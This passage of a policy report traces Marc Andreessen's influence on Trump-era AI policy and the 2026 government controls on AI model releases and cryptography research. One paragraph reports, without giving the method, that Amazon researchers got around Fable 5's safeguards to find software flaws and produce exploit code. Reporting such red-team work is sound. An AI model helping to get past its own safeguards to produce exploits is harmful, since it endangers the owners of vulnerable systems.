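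AI would also have been harder to control by law than nuclear weapons. Making a nuclear bomb takes uranium or plutonium, which a government can guard even after the physics leaks out. The linear algebra used in AI is in undergraduate textbooks, and Google researchers published the design behind today's language models in 2017. The government could more plausibly have tried to keep new training methods secret, as AI companies already do for commercial reasons.

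### Cryptography

The government has come closest to policing mathematics in cryptography, the science of codes. In 1977 an employee of the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the government, warned an engineering society that publishing cryptography research could violate arms export laws, without mentioning where he worked. Two Stanford students took legal advice and let their professor, Martin Hellman, present their papers. The next year the government ordered a Wisconsin computer scientist, George Davida, to keep an encryption device secret after he applied for a patent, then backed down when he and his university protested. Researchers and the NSA eventually settled on a voluntary system in which researchers could show the agency their papers before publication.

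A British case shows that keeping a discovery secret may not stop others from making it. In 1973 Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the code-breaking agency GCHQ, invented an encryption method that the agency kept secret until 1997. Three researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology independently found essentially the same method and published it in 1977. It went on to protect much of the internet.

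The issue arose again in 2026, under Trump. Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, saying that researchers at both companies, while testing unreleased models, had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had told the government, consulted it on what to disclose, and restricted access to the findings. They did not announce a pause in the research, but VandeHei (2026) reported in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the administration had asked for one. VandeHei was unsure whether every company had agreed. Two unnamed sources told Reuters that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all paused, in a story The Jerusalem Post published as *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*.

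Reuters also reported that the NSA was considering going further by requiring security clearances for sensitive cryptography work in the AI industry and asking to see important findings first. Reuters couldn't establish whether these would be formal rules or who would enforce them. A clearance requirement would be the toughest American restriction on cryptography since the 1990s, when officials tried and failed to control the spread of strong encryption software. Sam Altman said on a16z's podcast that the government was right to decide "who sees what when" in this field.

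The NSA's request covered what AI had discovered in the mathematics of codes, not the mathematics that companies use to build AI. It therefore doesn't show that the official in May 2024 was describing a real plan, but it does make the remark sound less far-fetched. In the 1970s the NSA had to deal with academics across the country, many of whom wanted to publish. In 2026 it could go to three companies that already had reasons to keep their work private, and it apparently got much of what it wanted without a new law. A government that wanted to keep new AI training methods secret could start the same way, though it would have no such influence over researchers in other countries.

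## Andreessen's role under Trump and the AI restrictions of 2026

In the first year of Trump's second term, Andreessen got most of what he had asked for on AI. But in June 2026, the administration forced Anthropic to withdraw its two newest models and asked OpenAI to offer its next model only to customers officials had approved. These measures lasted only a few weeks, but they gave the government more direct control over AI companies than any policy Biden had published.

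### Andreessen's posts and informal influence

Andreessen began as an informal helper. He spent about half his time at Mar-a-Lago in the weeks after the election, and The Washington Post reported in January 2025 that he was recruiting people for jobs across the new administration. Some were at the Department of Government Efficiency, Elon Musk's cost-cutting operation, where Andreessen jokingly called himself an unpaid intern. He had no announced post there, and he may not have decided who was hired.

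Two people from Andreessen's firm joined the government. Scott Kupor, a16z's first employee, became director of the Office of Personnel Management, which oversees the civil service. Sriram Krishnan, a former a16z partner, became the White House's senior policy adviser on AI. According to *Trump's top AI adviser Sriram Krishnan is stepping down* (Constantin, 2026), Krishnan played a central role in the administration's AI Action Plan. In May 2026 he helped broker a deal in which Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give the government access to new models before release, with 30 days for officials to assess them. The next month he announced that he would leave at the end of June to start an outside institution on AI policy. Critics now compare the system of pre-release review he helped build with the alleged Biden plan, but nothing public shows that Andreessen directed Krishnan's work.

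In March 2026, Trump appointed Andreessen to his first formal post, on the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST). The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Announces Appointments to President’s Council of Advisors* (2026) names 13 members, including Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. David Sacks co-chairs the council with Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science office. Only one of the 13 is a university scientist, which the American Institute of Physics (AIP) described as an apparent departure from earlier councils.

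At the end of June, Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, named Andreessen to the Defense Policy Board, another 13-member panel. Both panels only give advice and cannot make rules, award contracts or approve AI models. PCAST makes recommendations to the president, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Launches PCAST to Restore American Leadership* (2025), and the board advises the Pentagon's civilian leaders on strategy.

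In *Marc Andreessen joins the Pentagon’s board, and the old line blurs*, Stanciuc (2026) points out that the board's advice helps shape which technologies the military buys, and that a16z has invested billions in defense companies. Andreessen's financial disclosure is confidential, so outsiders can't compare his holdings with his advice. Stanciuc accepts that the appointment is legal. Federal ethics law generally bars government advisers from working on matters that affect their own finances, but this rule is easier to enforce for a single contract than for a discussion about whether the Pentagon should buy more drones.

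White House spokesperson Kush Desai has answered a broader complaint, about the access Trump gives tech investors. He said that Trump listens to "a variety of opinions" and that tech leaders' access to the president has widened America's lead, according to *The All-In-ification of Trump's AI agenda* (Basu, 2026). Desai's reply doesn't address whether an adviser may profit from his own advice.

### What he asked for and what Trump did

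Trump repealed the 2023 AI order on his first day back in office. Andreessen had wanted the repeal, but it is weak evidence of his influence, because Trump had promised it at a rally in Iowa in December 2023, seven months before the dinner at Bedminster.

In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House encouraged companies to publish open-weight models, promised to remove rules that slowed AI development, and proposed making computing power easier for startups and academics to get. All three policies fitted the Little Tech agenda, though Biden's Commerce Department had also supported open-weight models a year earlier. The plan also assigned the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department office, to evaluate frontier models for national security risks. Biden's officials had set up that office under another name and in 2024 had begun testing unreleased models with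 companies' consent.

Trump had less success in overriding state AI laws, which a16z and many other AI investors wanted him to replace with a single national standard. The Senate voted 99–1 in July 2025 to remove a ban on such laws from a budget bill. That December Trump issued an executive order on state AI laws, which the law firm Lathrop GPM describes as a forerunner of his June 2026 order on AI. A president can't cancel a state law by executive order, so the administration turned to the courts. By June 2026 the Justice Department had joined a lawsuit by xAI against Colorado, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

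Andreessen got relief on the two subjects of his July 2024 podcast other than AI. The proposed tax on unrealized gains did not advance after Biden left office, and the SEC dropped its case against Coinbase, an a16z investment, in February 2025.

Andreessen is not named in the best-documented case of tech leaders changing Trump's AI policy. In April 2026 Anthropic unveiled Mythos, a model so good at finding flaws in software that the company restricted who could use it. The White House then drafted an order on reviewing such models before release. Trump was due to sign it on 21 May but postponed it after speaking to Sacks, Musk and Zuckerberg, according to Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had both indicated they favored the voluntary vetting. Trump signed a weaker version on 2 June, after Sacks and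 industry leaders had objected that the planned 90-day review was far too long.

Andreessen sits on Meta's board with Zuckerberg and on the science council that Sacks co-chairs, so he had ways to make his views known. Whether he used them here can only be inferred.

### The restrictions of 2026

In the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), Trump told officials to develop classified tests of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The NSA director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners, and may work with officials to choose those partners. Trump specified in section 3(c) that these provisions do not authorize requiring a licence or approval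 to release a model.

Ten days later, on 12 June, the administration used a different power, sending Anthropic an export control directive. On 9 June the company had released two versions of a new model: Fable 5, with strong safeguards, for the public, and Mythos 5, with fewer, for a small group of organizations working on cyber defense. The directive barred all foreign nationals from using either one, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. To comply, Anthropic switched both models off for everyone, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) states that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time.

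The directive followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had got around Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to find several software flaws. The model also wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic later said that weaker models could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration code. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the report, but Katie Moussouris, a security expert with whom the company shared it, also said the government's response "seems way out of line" with its contents, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

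On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", in a letter quoted by Fortune (2026). The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time. It had also promised the government earlier access to future models, and staff and computing power for joint research. According to Fortune (2026), Lutnick wrote that officials had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests, a much broader aim than fixing one weakness.

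While Anthropic's models were still offline, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6, the first time the government had asked an American company to hold back a model before launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). One of the two was Kratsios's science office.

OpenAI released the model to about 20 companies on 26 June. Sam Altman told his staff that the government was approving access "customer by customer", Quartz (2026) reported. OpenAI presented the arrangement as voluntary but said it should not become the "long-term default", according to Roytburg and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*. CAISI ran further tests, Axios reported, and OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July. Altman said the company had made "many changes" during the talks but didn't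 describe them, according to Smillie (2026), in *Altman says OpenAI made 'many changes' during talks with U.S.*

By September the process had become more routine. The government reviewed OpenAI's Astra before its release. Astra was the first model the company had placed at its "critical" level of cyber capability. Altman said in Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* that the review was voluntary, adding, "But we of course did it." The White House had a framework for such reviews by then but did not plan to publish it. In December the NSA asked AI companies to pause some cryptography research, extending the government's informal requests from model releases to research.

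### How the restrictions compare with the alleged Biden plan

| What Andreessen said Biden officials planned | What the Trump administration did in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Confine AI to two or three companies | Set no limit on the number, but dealt mainly with about six large developers |
| Control those companies | Had one withdraw its models, and approved another's first customers |
| Stop startups from competing | Banned none, but kept its review criteria secret |
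| Classify areas of mathematics | Classified its tests of AI models, and asked for a pause in some cryptography research |

The 2026 restrictions most closely match Andreessen's account on government control. Biden's export rule of January 2025 would have let an American company sell access to its model without asking anyone. Trump's officials cut off American and foreign customers from one model for more than two weeks, and for a time had a say in which companies could buy another. Andreessen told Bari Weiss that Biden officials had described AI as "a game of two or three big companies working closely with the government", in the wording given by MRC Free Speech America (2026), a conservative site. The phrase "working closely with the government" fairly describes how Anthropic and OpenAI released their models in the summer of 2026.

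The first half fits less well. The administration dealt with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, xAI and Meta because few other American companies could train such models. Biden's officials seem to have expected the same. On the July 2024 podcast, in a passage Techdirt quotes, Horowitz complained that the White House thought it knew startups would be unimportant and "only a few companies will be able to field big models". The forecast he described was largely accurate for the most expensive models.

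The 2026 restrictions hurt startups but fell far short of banning them. Startups that build products on other companies' models had to wait two weeks for GPT-5.6 while about 20 approved companies could already use it. Startups that train their own models don't know what officials test for, and some critics expect the secrecy to favor larger companies, according to a later Techdirt article. The same article cites a report that the framework excludes open models, which would exempt many small developers from review.

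The administration classified its methods for measuring what models can do, but the mathematics for building them stayed public. The cryptography request is closer to what Andreessen described, though compliance was voluntary.

### Licensing or voluntary review

Dean Ball, who helped write the AI Action Plan as a White House adviser, thinks Trump has created a licensing system while denying it. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), published on the day of GPT-5.6's limited launch, he called it "a de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime" and said that nobody, including the administration, knows its requirements. He argued that until a safety standard existed, officials would answer "no" whenever a company asked to release a model to the public.

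That prediction was too pessimistic, as officials cleared Fable 5 four days later and GPT-5.6 within two weeks. His complaint about unknown requirements has proved more accurate, because companies outside the process still can't read the framework.

Other critics worry about favoritism. In February 2026 Trump had ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, after a dispute over the company's terms for military use. Adam Thierer, of the libertarian R Street Institute, said in the institute's *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight. That lasted 2 weeks* that the administration's priority seemed to have shifted to "taking down Anthropic". Officials' request to OpenAI in June is some evidence against favoritism, since Altman was on good terms with the White House. But that request came before launch, whereas Anthropic received a legal order three days after launch.

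Mike Masnick criticizes Andreessen and Horowitz, arguing that Trump has put in place "a much dumber and much worse version" of what they accused Biden of doing. He is right that Trump went further than Biden's published rules. But the two men's silence about it is weak evidence that they never cared about the policy, since investors with business before the government have other reasons to keep quiet.

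The administration argues that review is voluntary and responds to a real danger. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) presents the June order mainly as a way to protect government systems and critical infrastructure from cyberattack. The danger is hard to dispute, because Anthropic itself says Mythos 5 can find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts.

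The June order makes review voluntary on its face, and Masnick mentions reports that Meta infuriated the administration by refusing to let officials vet its models. The directive to Anthropic was compulsory. OpenAI could legally have refused to limit GPT-5.6, but the request came two weeks after officials had shown, with the Anthropic directive, that they could restrict a rival's product.

### What Andreessen and Horowitz have said about it

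On 29 June, Masnick described Andreessen and Horowitz's response as "crickets", but Andreessen had posted a long satire about AI regulation on X around the time of the Anthropic shutdown. According to Coinlive, a crypto news site, half of it mocked regulators who would have banned the horse-drawn carriage, and the other half ironically praised the huge compliance industry that rules would create. He drew no single conclusion, and Coinlive's summary doesn't mention any criticism of Trump. Neither he nor Horowitz is widely reported to have directly defended or condemned the restrictions, though Andreessen talks and posts so much that a remark could easily have been missed.

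Andreessen and Horowitz could offer a reasonable defense. "When things start happening that do need regulation, then we should regulate them," Horowitz said on the July 2024 podcast, just before he compared AI rules to banning cars in advance. By that standard, the two men could accept a review of models that can already break into computer systems and still object to Biden's order, which came before such models existed. The defense is weaker for the Anthropic directive if Anthropic is right that older models could do everything described in the Amazon report.
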